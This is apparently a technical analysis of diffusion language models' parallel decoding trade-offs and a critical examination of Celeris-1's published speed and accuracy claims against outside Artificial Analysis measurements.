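Wen and colleagues asked how few passes a sampler needs if it chooses positions deterministically and can adapt to the tokens it has already fixed. For some simple sequences in which dependence fades with distance, the number grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the length. For 1,024 tokens, that is about 3.3, plus a constant. The best schedule first fixes widely spaced positions and then fills the gaps. On the same sequences, a sampler that fixes the most confident predictions first, breaking ties from the left, needs a number of passes proportional to the length. For a random ordering of n items, no such sampler can use fewer than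 about 0.75n passes if the permitted error is half a bit.

They also tested the spacing idea on two trained models and five kinds of text. With five passes, spacing gave held-out text a higher average likelihood than random order did with eight, and ran about 1.5 times as fast.

These results are mostly about masked diffusion. *Parallelism, critical windows, and separations among diffusion language models* (Chen and Wang, 2026) extends the dual total correlation result to models that start from random tokens or continuous noise. It also constructs a case in which those models need about √d passes for a sequence of length d, while masked diffusion needs about d. For a length of 1,024, that is 32 passes compared with 1,024, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The result for masked diffusion assumes that the network's small errors fall in the most harmful places, so it is weak evidence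 of how a trained network would perform.

Writing out intermediate work can also reduce the number of passes. *Diffusion Language Models are Provably Optimal Parallel Samplers* (2025) proves that a diffusion model that writes out its work can reach the smallest possible number of sequential steps, whereas an autoregressive model's number of steps grows with the total computation. Since Celeris-1 has no reasoning mode, a customer would have to ask for the intermediate work as part of the answer.

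### Tasks with weak and strong dependence

*ParallelBench* (Kang, Galim and colleagues, 2025) tests these predictions with 17 tasks. In ten of them, the model has to copy, reverse, edit or shuffle a waiting line of customers. The main tests used LLaDA 1.5, a later version of LLaDA, and lines of three to six names.

| Task | Total correlation of the answer | One token per pass | More tokens per pass |
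|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the line | 0 | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| Replace the name at a given position | 0 | Below 50% | Stable |
| Replace one name at random | Up to 1.44 bits | Nearly perfect | Falls quickly |
| Shuffle the line | Grows without limit | Nearly perfect | Falls to zero |

The second and third rows are the most informative. Replacing a name at a given position was harder for the model, but parallel decoding didn't lower accuracy further because the prompt determines every token of the answer. Replacing a name at random was easy one token at a time but harder in parallel, because the model has to change exactly one position while choosing the token at each position independently of its choices at the others.

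The shuffle result follows from arithmetic. If a sampler fixes two of ten names per pass, it has a 9/10 chance of picking two different names in the first pass, then 7/8, 5/6, 3/4 and 1/2 in the next four. Multiplying these gives a 25% chance of a valid answer. If it fixes all ten names at once, the chance is 0.04%.

Kang and colleagues then trained the model further on these tasks. Accuracy at replacing a name at a given position rose to nearly 100% and held up under parallel decoding. Accuracy at shuffling and random replacement still fell with more tokens per pass, as the theory predicts. Two samplers that let a masked model revise earlier tokens without further training did not improve results on the waiting-line tasks. Asking the model to write out intermediate steps helped, but took eight times as many output tokens.

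Ordinary writing showed the same pattern. Grammar scores were nearly perfect with one token per pass. With more tokens per pass, they fell slowly for paraphrasing, where the source text narrows the choices, and fastest when the model had to make a sentence from unrelated words.

Parallel decoding should therefore work well for copying a customer's name, order number and date into fixed fields, because the source determines each field. It would work less well for inventing a customer with a matching name and email address, because the model has to choose the address at the same time as the name it depends on.

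Arithmetic is difficult for a different reason. The question determines the answer, so the total correlation is zero, but the network may be unable to work out a later step until the earlier ones are in the text. This probably explains the results for Sumi, an open model that starts from random tokens. *Sumi* (2026) reports that the model's accuracy on two programming tests stayed within one or two answers of the baseline at up to four tokens per pass, while its accuracy on the arithmetic test GSM8K fell at two. Each test had only 30 questions, so small differences mean little.

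Larger tests on code show a clearer loss of accuracy as the number of tokens per pass rises. *Learning to Couple* (2026) tested the open model Dream on MBPP, a set of short programming problems. Dream solved 50.3% of them at two tokens per pass, 42.8% at four and 32.7% at eight. After training to choose the tokens in each pass jointly, it solved 52.1%, 49.4% and 39.3%. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered all three scores, so the gains did not come from extra training alone.

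In *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Zhong, Gu and colleagues (2026) found that masked diffusion models still lagged behind autoregressive models of similar size, and attributed this mainly to weakened dependence between tokens. They also found that the number of tokens a model fixes at once varies with the subject and the stage of reasoning.

### Confidence thresholds and caching

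Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-dLLM*, gave a condition under which a confidence threshold is safe. Suppose a sampler fixes n tokens in one pass, taking the most likely token at each position, and each has a probability above 1 − ε. If

(n + 1) × ε ≤ 1

then those tokens also form the most likely combination. Two tokens need probabilities above about 67%, nine tokens need 90% and 99 tokens need 99%. A fixed threshold of 90% therefore guarantees the result for up to nine tokens at a time.

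Fast-dLLM combines such a threshold with approximate caching. LLaDA's keys and values change slightly whenever the text changes, but Fast-dLLM reuses the stored ones until a block is complete. The researchers tested LLaDA on an Nvidia A100 chip with one request at a time, a 90% threshold and answers of up to 256 tokens. The speeds below cover the whole answer.

| Test | Plain LLaDA | With threshold and caching |
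|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3%, 6.7 tokens per second | 78.5%, 54.4 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 33.5%, 9.1 | 33.2%, 51.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 41.5%, 30.5 | 43.3%, 114.1 |
| MBPP (programming) | 29.4%, 6.0 | 28.2%, 44.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 57.1%, 15.7 | 54.0%, 36.0 |

Most of the accuracy changes are small. The largest, a loss of about three points on IFEval, seems to come from caching. The score was still 57.1% with the threshold alone but 53.6% with caching alone.

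The paper's headline figure is a speedup of 27.6 times, for answers of up to 1,024 tokens after a long prompt. Plain LLaDA produced only 0.7 tokens per second because it reprocesses the whole text in every pass. The faster version produced 19.3 tokens per second, which is not especially fast, so a large speedup can reflect a slow baseline.

Lowering the threshold on GSM8K from 90% to 50% raised the average from 3.25 tokens per pass to about 7, but reduced accuracy. At a similar average, using a threshold was still more accurate than fixing the number of tokens per pass. Kang and colleagues also found that high thresholds beat fixed numbers, but that accuracy dropped quickly at low ones. Choosing the best threshold for each question in hindsight would have been much faster than using a single threshold, at similar accuracy.

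Even a high threshold can fail. If the task is to replace one random name in a line of 20, the original name has a 95% chance of staying at each position. A sampler with a 90% threshold therefore keeps all 20 at once and replaces none. The condition from Wu and colleagues does not cover this case, because it requires probabilities above about 95.2% for 20 tokens.

Whether tokens depend on each other can't be inferred from their separate probabilities. Two positions at 50% each could be the halves of a city name, or an unrelated color and size. *How Much Dependency Can a Marginal Rule See?* (Asadov, Kayumov and colleagues, 2026) tested how well these probabilities predict the total correlation, a measure of dependence between tokens, in four masked models. In three of them, the best prediction was off by about one bit, as much as the whole dependence between the two words of a city name in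 the earlier example.

Newer samplers reduce the number of passes further:

- *Measured Coupling for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) takes account of the dependence between tokens. On the open model LLaDA-1.5, its method needed 1.3 to 1.6 times fewer passes than a sampler that treats tokens as independent. Accuracy changed by between −2.4 and +1.8 points.
- *PACT* (2026) presents a rule that needed fewer passes than every published rule in its comparison at the same quality. The advantage was small at a few tokens per pass and grew at higher speeds. Its answers were as varied as those from one token per pass, so the saving did not come from repeating a few safe answers.

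A developer can also change the model itself. Existing open models still needed nearly one pass per token for their best results, so *dParallel* trains a model to predict more tokens with high confidence in earlier passes.

### Speed with several requests at once

In *How Efficient Are Diffusion Language Models?*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) criticized earlier speed tests for running one request at a time, fixing answer lengths and using different software for each model. They ran three models of similar size on GSM8K problems, using the same Nvidia A800 chip and the same software. The models were LLaDA, the autoregressive model Llama 3.1, and Fast-dLLM v2, which generates text in blocks. They timed each run from the start of generation to the last token.

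When the models generated about one token per pass, Llama was the fastest at every length and LLaDA the slowest. With one request at a time, a confidence threshold raised the output speed of Fast-dLLM v2 from 46 to 142 tokens per second, making it faster than Llama. But Llama was faster again at larger batch sizes.

Later tests found the same reversal at larger batch sizes.

| Test | Diffusion model | Batch size at which autoregressive models take the lead |
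|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 920-token prompts | Fast-dLLM v2 | Above 2 |
| Peng and colleagues, 40-token prompts | Fast-dLLM v2 | Above 4 |
| *Optimus* | Blocks of 32 tokens, 3.8 tokens per pass | Above 16 |
| Thakoor | DiffusionGemma, about 20 tokens per pass | Around 32 |

*Optimus* (2026) reports that the diffusion model produced up to 3.2 times as much text per second as the autoregressive model at small batch sizes, while the autoregressive model produced up to 6.2 times as much at large ones. *Sangam* (2026) measured the cause. For the diffusion models LLaDA and Dream, the time per pass rose steeply with batch size, so total output stopped increasing beyond a few requests per batch. For two autoregressive models of similar size, the time per pass rose only slowly up to a batch size of 64.

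The exact crossover depends on the model, the software and the length of the prompt, so the differences in the table aren't due to progress alone. Peng and colleagues also ran Llama without speculative decoding, a technique that would have made it faster at small batch sizes.

### Applying the results to Celeris-1

If Celeris-1 chooses several tokens independently in a pass, it faces the same trade-off as the open models, whatever its size. It could avoid mixed names entirely if an autoregressive model checks its drafts. The company's description fits either design.

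The open-model results can't show how many tokens Celeris-1 can finalize per pass before its accuracy falls. LLaDA finalized about three with a cautious threshold, and DiffusionGemma averages about 20 after further training. The results also can't show how many requests Celeris processes together.

Standard tests may not reveal the problem either. On a multiple-choice test such as MMLU-Pro, the final answer is a single letter, so tokens have little chance to clash. Kang and colleagues found that GSM8K, MATH and IFEval cover only a narrow range of difficulty for parallel decoding.

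Kang and colleagues used an API to test Mercury, Inception Labs' closed commercial diffusion model, on reversing and shuffling lines of 5 to 20 names. Mercury reversed the lines almost perfectly, but it failed at shuffling more often as the lines got longer. Autoregressive models did better at shuffling than at reversing.

The same test would work on Celeris-1. If it reversed long lists correctly but repeated or dropped names when shuffling them, it would probably be choosing too many dependent tokens at once. If it shuffled them correctly but consistently took longer than when copying lists of the same length, it would probably be using extra passes to avoid errors. Because response time also varies with traffic, a tester would need to alternate between shuffling and copying and repeat each many times.

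## Celeris's own tests of speed and accuracy

Celeris has published a median response time of 158 milliseconds, scores on four accuracy tests, and the results of a speed test with long answers. It ran the speed test on July 22 and 23, 2026, and its own material gives July 22 as the release date.

### The speed test

Celeris sent ten prompts of about 1,000 tokens each to its own API and six rival APIs. It sent each prompt five times, so each API produced 50 answers. Celeris capped the answers at 1,024 tokens and turned reasoning off in all the models.

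Celeris-1's median output speed was 1,626 tokens per second according to one account of the test and 1,664 according to another. The fastest rival was Mercury 2, a diffusion model from Inception Labs, at 339. Mercury 2's speed seems to include the wait for the first token, but it is unclear whether Celeris-1's does.

Response times are easier to compare because they always run from the request to the end of the answer.

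| Model | Median response time | Multiple of Celeris-1's time | Tokens per second if the answer reached the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celeris-1 | 0.58 seconds | 1 | 1,766 |
| Mercury 2 | 3.10 seconds | 5.3 | 330 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 7.59 seconds | 13.1 | 135 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 14.78 seconds | 25.5 | 69 |

The last column divides 1,024 tokens by the response time, which includes the wait for the first token. For Celeris-1, the result is higher than either published speed, which suggests that its answers usually ended before reaching the cap. At 1,626 tokens per second, the model would produce 943 tokens in 0.58 seconds. This is a rough estimate, because the median speed and the median response time can come from different answers.

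The two published speeds for Celeris-1 differ by only 2.3%, so it is unlikely that one includes the wait for the first token and the other leaves it out. An answer of 943 tokens takes 0.580 seconds at the lower speed and 0.567 at the higher one. If that were the difference, the wait would be only 13 milliseconds, in which the request would have to cross the network and the model would have to read 1,000 tokens and produce its first text.

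The figures more likely come from different runs, since Celeris tested on two days. Celeris may also have calculated the median in two ways, for example by using the median of all 50 answers in one account and the median of the ten prompts' medians in the other.

### The claims of 4.8 and 24 times

Celeris says that its model is 4.8 times as fast as Mercury 2. This matches the lower of its two speeds:

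1,626 / 339 = 4.80

The higher speed would give 4.9.

The other claim, which Techstrong.ai reported from the announcement, is that Celeris-1 produces output 24 times as fast as GPT-5. That would put GPT-5 at about 68 or 69 tokens per second, depending on which Celeris-1 speed the company used. The table gives 69 for a GPT-5 answer that reached the cap, so the claim is consistent with the response times. Dividing Celeris-1's higher speed of 1,664 by the unrounded 69.3 gives 24.0, while dividing its lower speed of 1,626 gives 23.5. Celeris may therefore have used the higher speed for this claim and the lower speed for the other, although rounding leaves some doubt.

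Both claimed figures are slightly lower than the ratios of response times, which are 5.3 and 25.5, probably because the answers differed in length. If Celeris-1 typically wrote 943 tokens and GPT-5 wrote 1,024, Celeris-1 finished sooner partly because it wrote 8% less.

### Why Mercury 2 scored 339

Inception Labs says that Mercury 2 produces more than 1,000 tokens per second on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price*, an outside source, listed Mercury 2 at 939 tokens per second on July 24, the week of Celeris's test. It was the fastest model on the page.

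Most of the gap probably comes from when timing starts. Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* shows that the firm began including the wait for the first token in output speed only on November 3, 2026. Its July figure therefore leaves the wait out. If Mercury 2 writes 1,000 tokens per second once it has started, a 1,024-token answer takes 1.02 seconds to write. The median response took 3.10 seconds, which leaves 2.08 seconds of waiting:

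1,024 / (2.08 + 1.02) ≈ 330 tokens per second

This is close to the 339 that Celeris reported. The same service can therefore score about 1,000 or about 340 while writing at the same speed.

Celeris's figures don't show what caused the two seconds of waiting. The request may have waited in a queue, or Mercury 2 may have been reading the prompt and working on its first block of text. Mercury 2 may also have been writing more slowly than usual because its servers were busy, in which case the wait was shorter than two seconds.

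The maker's figure may also cover less of the system than Celeris's does. *LLM Benchmarking Terminology* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, the internet standards body, distinguishes the speed of the model engine from the speed that API users observe. The engine's speed excludes network transport, authentication, request routing and safety filtering. The draft requires testers to state which speed they measured and not to compare the two without adjustment. A speed quoted for a particular chip may describe only the engine, whereas Celeris tested Mercury 2 through its API.

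The cap on answer length made the wait a larger share of Mercury 2's response time. With the same two-second wait, a 5,000-token answer from Mercury 2 would take 7.08 seconds, or about 706 tokens per second including the wait. If Celeris-1 kept to 1,626 tokens per second on an answer of that length, it would be 2.3 times as fast as Mercury 2, not 4.8. The published ratio is fair for answers of around 1,000 tokens, where a user would wait about five times as long for Mercury 2, but it shouldn't be applied to much longer ones.

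### The 158-millisecond response time

The 158-millisecond median response time must come from requests with shorter answers, because the median in the long-answer test was 580 milliseconds.

At 1,626 tokens per second, 158 milliseconds is enough for

0.158 × 1,626 ≈ 257 tokens

That is roughly 190 English words if the model spends the whole time writing. But the request also has to reach the server, the model has to read the prompt, and the answer has to travel back. If those steps take 100 milliseconds, 58 remain for writing, which is enough for 94 tokens, or about 70 words. The model could produce a label, a few extracted details or a short spoken reply in that time, but not a page of text.

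The wait also depends on the length of the prompt and the distance between the tester and the server. A round trip between the east and west coasts of the United States takes roughly 70 milliseconds, almost half of the 158 milliseconds. Artificial Analysis's July 24 page listed Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as having the shortest wait for a first token, at 0.35 seconds, but the firm's default prompts were then about 10,000 tokens long. In November, Artificial Analysis measured a wait of 0.73 seconds for Celeris-1's first answer token, averaged over workloads that include much longer prompts than those in Celeris's speed test.

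Techstrong.ai does not define "median response latency", which could mean the time to the complete response or the time to the first token. The complete response is the more natural reading. If Celeris meant the time to the first token, the answers could have been any length, and the figure could have come from the long-answer test. Celeris would need to publish the prompts and answer lengths to settle this.

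The claim of 24 times does not apply to very short answers. Celeris-1 takes about 6 milliseconds to write ten tokens at 1,626 tokens per second, while GPT-5 takes about 145 milliseconds at 69 tokens per second. If both services spent another 150 milliseconds on everything else, Celeris-1 would respond in 156 milliseconds and GPT-5 in 295. Celeris-1 would then be only about twice as fast, and most of its response time would be spent on work other than diffusion.

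### Accuracy scores

Celeris reports four scores for the model.

| Test | What the model has to do | Celeris-1 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Answer multiple-choice questions in subjects such as law, physics and economics | 75.9% |
| GSM8K | Solve school mathematics problems that take several steps | 93.7% |
| IFEval | Follow instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a ban on commas | 80.8% |
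| DROP | Read a passage and answer questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic | 81.4% |

In Celeris's comparison on MMLU-Pro, Celeris-1 scored 75.9%, GPT-5 81.9%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 73.0% and Mercury 2 63.7%. Guessing would score about 10%, since most of the questions have ten options. Celeris-1 made about a third more errors than GPT-5 (24.1% against 18.1%) and about a third fewer than Mercury 2.

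MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions. If Celeris used all of them, chance in the selection of questions accounts for less than one point in either direction, so the lead of 2.9 points over Gemini 2.5 Flash is probably real under the conditions of the test. Those conditions can matter more than chance, since a different prompt or a different rule for extracting the chosen letter can change a score by a few points. Artificial Analysis reports 78% for Celeris-1 on the same test, slightly better than the company's own figure, so Celeris does not seem to have exaggerated this result.

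Celeris-1 was more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Flash and, in the table of response times, faster than the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash. Because these are different models, the results don't show that Celeris-1 beats any single Google model on both measures.

The GSM8K score is the most relevant to the trade-off between speed and accuracy, because open diffusion models often lose accuracy on this test when they fix more tokens per pass. Celeris-1 scores 93.7%, well above the 79.3% that Wu and colleagues measured for LLaDA at one token per pass. Celeris-1 either handles the dependence between steps or slows down enough to avoid errors. But GSM8K has been public since 2021, and most strong models now do well on it, so it can't distinguish good models from excellent ones. A model may also have seen the questions in training.

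IFEval has only 541 prompts, so chance alone could move the score by about three points in either direction. Testers can score it by whole prompts or by individual instructions. If a prompt asks for three paragraphs, no commas and a title, a model that omits only the title fails the prompt but gets two of the three instructions right. The score by instruction is therefore usually higher, so Celeris's score can be compared with another company's only if both used the same method.

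DROP has a similar complication, because testers can require an exact match or give partial credit for overlapping words. It is still a useful addition to the other tests because it measures whether a model can work with facts in a supplied text. For instance, a passage about a football game might list five field goals, and the model might have to calculate the difference in yards between the longest and the shortest. Many business uses are similar, such as finding the largest unpaid invoice in a customer's account history.

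For a diffusion model, it also matters whether the company measured speed and accuracy with the same settings. A developer can use more conservative sampler settings for an accuracy test and less conservative ones for a speed test. Both results would be correct, but a customer could not get both at once. Celeris's speed test did not score the answers, and its accuracy scores come without speeds. A test that recorded the response time and correctness of every answer would remove this doubt.

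### Prompts and truncated answers

Celeris wrote the ten prompts itself. This matters more for a diffusion model than for a plain autoregressive one, because the number of passes depends on the task. DiffusionGemma, for example, needed almost twice as many passes per block for contest programming as for school mathematics. A company could therefore raise its model's measured speed considerably by choosing predictable tasks, even unintentionally.

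Repeating each of the ten prompts five times shows how much the speed varies between requests, but it provides much weaker evidence about other kinds of text than fifty different prompts would. Repetition may also let services reuse stored computation from an earlier copy of the prompt, which shortens the wait. This effect is probably small for prompts of 1,000 tokens, and it could help a rival as easily as Celeris.

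The cap of 1,024 tokens cut off many answers. Mercury 2's speed multiplied by its response time gives about 1,050 tokens, which suggests that its typical answer reached the cap. Cutting answers short makes response times easier to compare because the models write similar amounts, but it hides how long a user would wait for a finished answer. If one model needs 1,100 tokens for a task and another needs 2,500, both stop at 1,024, although the second would take more than twice as long to finish at the same speed.

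Companies also divide text into tokens differently, so 1,024 tokens from one model can contain more words than 1,024 from another. If Celeris-1 used 10% more tokens than GPT-5 for the same text, counting each model's own tokens would overstate Celeris-1's relative speed by 10%. Artificial Analysis counted tokens the same way for all models until November, when it switched to the counts that each provider reports. Comparing words or characters per second would avoid the problem.

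### Timing and server load

Celeris did not time every provider in the same way, which favors any provider whose clock started at the first token.

In the published figures for Mercury 2 and GPT-5, speed multiplied by response time comes to roughly the 1,024-token cap, so their speeds were probably measured over the whole request. Celeris-1's figures are consistent with timing from either the start of the request or the first token. The comparison with these two models is fair if Celeris-1 was also timed from the start of the request, but it favors Celeris if timing began at the first token.

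Suppose Celeris-1 took 0.2 seconds to produce its first token and then generated 1,626 tokens per second for the remaining 0.38 seconds. It would generate about 618 tokens, and its speed over the whole request would be 1,065 tokens per second. That would make it 3.1 times as fast as Mercury 2, instead of 4.8 times. This example requires Celeris-1's answers to be much shorter than its rivals', so it is closer to a worst case than a likely one.

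For providers that Celeris timed only from the first token, the opposite bias makes Celeris-1's lead look smaller. Response times avoid both biases, so they are the better evidence from this test.

The timing of the test probably helped Celeris too. A new service has few customers in its first two days, so its servers can process requests in small batches, which give diffusion its greatest advantage. The rival services were handling their usual traffic. Artificial Analysis measures every model under concurrent load, and its terms forbid providers from processing its requests in smaller batches than they use for ordinary customers. No outside firm enforced such a rule in Celeris's test. By the end of November, Artificial Analysis measured 720 tokens per second for Celeris-1, including the wait, though on a different mix of tasks.

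### The choice of rivals

Turning reasoning off makes rivals faster, so the rule worked against Celeris in the speed test. On MMLU-Pro, it probably helped Celeris by lowering the scores of models that have a reasoning mode, including GPT-5 and Mercury 2. The rule is reasonable for a customer who needs an answer immediately, but one who can wait ten seconds would want to see GPT-5's score with reasoning on.

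GPT-5 was also an old model by the time of the test. OpenAI released it in August 2025, and by July 24, 2026, the company's highest-ranked model on Artificial Analysis's page was GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5's speed is therefore a poor guide to the speed of the newer models OpenAI's customers could buy that month, which could have been faster or slower.

OpenAI had also started to sell a model designed for speed, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, which launched in February, runs on Cerebras chips and is meant for real-time coding, according to Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI. It would have been a closer match for Celeris-1 than GPT-5, at least on programming tasks. Willison reported the same month that the hardware startup Taalas was running Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, at 17,000 tokens per second on custom chips. Celeris-1 was the fastest of the seven services in Celeris's own test,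 but the test doesn't show that it is the fastest language model.

Other services might have taken second place from Mercury 2. Digital Today reports that Artificial Analysis measured 981 tokens per second for Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model, on Cerebras chips, but that service took 5.6 seconds to answer a 10,000-token prompt with 500 tokens. Writing 500 tokens at that speed takes about half a second, so the other five seconds went to reading the prompt, reasoning or waiting. A high output speed would therefore not have guaranteed a good response time in Celeris's test, although shorter prompts and no reasoning would have helped.

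### Celeris's replies

Celeris says that it copied its workload from Artificial Analysis, which has a standard test with prompts of about 1,000 tokens. This is good evidence that Celeris didn't pick an unusual prompt length to suit its model. Artificial Analysis made 10,000-token prompts its default in March 2026, four months before Celeris's test, but it still published results for the shorter prompts.

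The answer is less convincing about the prompts themselves. Artificial Analysis draws its prompts from a large and varied set. It says variety matters because techniques such as speculative decoding make speed depend on the type of output. Celeris used ten prompts of its own, matched to those in length. Artificial Analysis also repeats its measurements over several days, while Celeris's results cover only two.

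Celeris has also offered its raw data and test code. An outside researcher could use the start time, first-token time, finish time and token count of every answer to recalculate all the speeds with a single method. The same data would show which of the two medians is right, how many answers reached the cap, and how slow the slowest answers were. With the code, the researcher could repeat the test on new prompts and newer rivals.

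The offer can't resolve the question of server load unless the data include Celeris's batch sizes. A new run would measure the service under current traffic, so only the original records can confirm the July figures.

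## What Artificial Analysis measured

Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their public APIs. It has followed Celeris-1 since the summer of 2026. In its tests, the model is very fast and does fairly well on multiple-choice questions, but scores almost zero on long tasks with tools.

### How the firm tests speed

Artificial Analysis uses four workloads. Three consist of single requests, with prompts of about 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens. In the fourth, the model works as an agent, carrying out a task over several turns by calling tools, such as a program that runs code, and reading the results. The firm runs the tests every six hours, with several requests in progress at once, and sends every API the same prompts and tasks in each run.

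For each workload, Artificial Analysis takes the median of the samples in each run and averages those medians over the past five days. This average covers 20 runs, so a single bad run has a limited effect. The headline figure is the average of the workloads' results.

Artificial Analysis sends all its requests from one Google Cloud region in the central United States, and the measured wait includes network time. Its *Benchmarking Methodology* explains that the firm wants to measure the speed customers experience, which can be well below a chip's maximum.

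Artificial Analysis checks that providers don't give its requests special treatment by sending identical requests from separate accounts, which it sets up as an ordinary developer would. It can remove a provider that breaks its terms and announce the reason.

### Output speed from August to December

The firm's figures for Celeris-1 fall into two groups, because it changed its method on November 3.

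| Date in 2026 | Output speed, tokens per second | Wait for the first token | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early August | 2,158 | – | Not stated |
| September 9 | 1,412 | 0.59 seconds | 10,000-token prompts |
| October 20 | 1,533 | 0.57 | 10,000-token prompts |
| October 25 | 1,581 | 0.55 | 10,000-token prompts |
| October 26 | 1,521 | 0.56 | 10,000-token prompts |
| November 9 | – | 1.70 | Average of workloads |
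| November 17 | – | 0.66 to 0.69 | Average of workloads |
| November 29 | 720 | 0.73 | Average of workloads |
| December 2 | – | 0.68 | Average of workloads |

The speeds from before November leave out the wait for the first token. The highest speed Artificial Analysis recorded in October was 1,581 tokens per second, on the 25th. This is slightly below the 1,626 and 1,664 that Celeris published from its own test in July, even though Artificial Analysis used prompts ten times as long. The measurements support Celeris's claim about how fast the model writes once it has started.

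The August figure comes from secondhand reports and is harder to interpret. A difference in prompt length might explain the drop from 2,158 to 1,412. The change of definition can't, because the old method was still in use in September. NanoGPT's listing from launch week gave Celeris-1 an 8K-token context window, too small for a 10,000-token prompt. If that limit still applied in early August, Artificial Analysis must have used shorter prompts, and a model usually generates text faster after a short prompt because each pass has less stored data to read.

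The product had also changed by September 9. On that date, *Celeris-1 Benchmarks y análisis de proveedores de API*, the Spanish version of Artificial Analysis's provider page, already listed the larger context window, tool calling and the lower prices. The price cut could have brought in more customers and led Celeris to process more requests together, which would make each answer slower. Artificial Analysis's figures don't include Celeris's traffic, so they can't show how much the cut affected speed.

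### How the new definition lowers the speed

Including the wait has a large effect on a model that writes this fast. Suppose a model waits 0.73 seconds and then writes 1,000 tokens at 1,500 tokens per second. Writing takes 0.67 seconds, so the whole request takes 1.40 seconds:

1,000 / (0.73 + 0.67) ≈ 716 tokens per second

The old method would have reported 1,500. Changing the definition alone can therefore halve the figure, and in this example the result is close to the 720 that Artificial Analysis reported on November 29. This doesn't prove that the definition caused the whole drop, because the result depends heavily on answer length, and the real answers may have been longer or shorter than 1,000 tokens.

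| Tokens in the answer | Writing time at 1,500 tokens per second | Speed with a 0.73-second wait included |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.07 seconds | 126 |
| 300 | 0.20 | 323 |
| 1,000 | 0.67 | 716 |
| 5,000 | 3.33 | 1,231 |

Agent sessions probably lower the average. An agent often writes only a short command before waiting for a tool. Artificial Analysis excludes the time tools take to run, but the model still has to read the result and start a new reply on every turn. The headline speed might therefore not match the speed of any one workload. For example, if Celeris-1 averaged 918 tokens per second on the three single-request workloads and 126 in agent sessions, its headline speed would be 720.

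The October data also suggest that the service had not slowed down much. On October 26, Artificial Analysis calculated that Celeris-1 needed 0.89 seconds to return a 500-token answer, including the wait. That works out at

500 / 0.89 ≈ 560 tokens per second

Under the new definition, the October service would therefore have scored less than 720 on answers of that length, when its headline speed was above 1,500.

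On the same day, the firm also added the agent workload, replaced the 72-hour median with a five-day average, began counting a failed request as a speed of zero, and switched to each provider's own token counts. To isolate the effect of the definition, the firm would have to calculate both speeds from the same requests.

Failed requests probably had little effect on the results. Artificial Analysis listed an error rate for Celeris-1 of 0.0% on November 17 and 1.9% on December 2. A few failed requests barely change the median of a run. An outage that made every request in one run fail would lower the five-day average by about 5%.

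Other models' figures fell too. Mercury 2 fell from 455 tokens per second on Artificial Analysis' *Inception* page earlier in the fall to 338 on its *Mercury 2* page on November 26. That is a 26% drop, compared with 53% for Celeris-1 between October 26 and November 29. A larger drop for Celeris-1 makes sense, because waiting takes up more of the total time when a model generates text very quickly. Mercury 2 also writes out reasoning, which counts as output and makes each request longer.

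### The wait for the first token

In Artificial Analysis's test, Celeris-1 took between 0.55 and 0.59 seconds to produce its first token on 10,000-token prompts. In Celeris's own test, the median time for a complete answer was 0.58 seconds. Artificial Analysis's prompts were ten times as long, which explains at least part of the difference, and the model processed them while handling other requests from the firm.

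These waits are more than three times the company's median response time of 158 milliseconds, so customers who send long documents are unlikely to get answers that quickly.

Since November, Artificial Analysis has emphasized time to first answer token, which includes any time a model spends reasoning before it answers. Celeris-1 has no reasoning mode, so its time to first answer token equals its time to first token. For Celeris-1, only the workload changed, from 10,000-token prompts to an average across all workloads.

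The first result after the change was much worse: on November 9, Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de Celeris-1* gave a wait of 1.70 seconds. By November 17, the wait had fallen to 0.69 seconds or slightly less, and it stayed near 0.7 into December. The median for comparable models hardly changed, from 1.88 seconds on November 9 to 1.94 on November 29, so the improvement was specific to Celeris-1.

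One slow workload could have caused the high figure. If three workloads had waits of 0.6 seconds and a fourth had a wait of 5 seconds, the average would be 1.7 seconds. The 100,000-token prompts are the most likely to be slow. Celeris may have then fixed the problem, or Artificial Analysis may have stopped getting results for the slow workload, since it averages only the workloads it could measure. Separate waits for each workload would show whether the service became faster or the average covered fewer workloads.

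At about 0.7 seconds, Celeris-1 starts its answers much sooner than the typical model of similar price that also answers without reasoning.

### Why the Intelligence Index fell from 12 to 6

The Intelligence Index combines a model's results on several tests into one score. Reports from early August gave Celeris-1 a score of 12. In October, Artificial Analysis gave it a 6.

The index itself had changed. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists version 4.1 from June and a minor update, 4.1.1, from August. Versions 4.2 and 4.3 followed in September, and the October score is from version 4.3.2.

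One of the September changes hurt Celeris-1 in particular. The firm removed GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on which Celeris-1 scores 63%. Version 4.1 gave scientific reasoning 24% of the total weight. If GPQA Diamond made up a third of that, it contributed

0.08 × 63 ≈ 5 points

to the August score. The firm also added AA-Briefcase, a test of office projects that makes up 15% of the new version and on which Celeris-1 gets no points. These two changes could account for most of the drop without any decline in the model.

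Scores from different versions are therefore easy to misread. Inception Labs' newer model, Mercury 2.5, has an index of 12, the same as Celeris-1 on the earlier version. But Mercury 2.5's score is from version 4.3.2, on which Celeris-1 has 6 and Mercury 2 has 11. The closest comparison on the earlier version is Google's DiffusionGemma, which had a slightly higher index than Celeris-1, 13.5 in July, according to LLMBase's *DiffusionGemma 26B A4B*.

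In October, Artificial Analysis again replaced several tests, in version 5.0 of its index. In mid-November it had no score for Celeris-1 on the next version, 5.0.1. By the end of the month, its page on the model featured a different measure, the Progress Index. The firm estimates this index with item response theory, a statistical method that accounts for the difficulty of each question, so that it can compare models released years apart.

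### The scores behind the index

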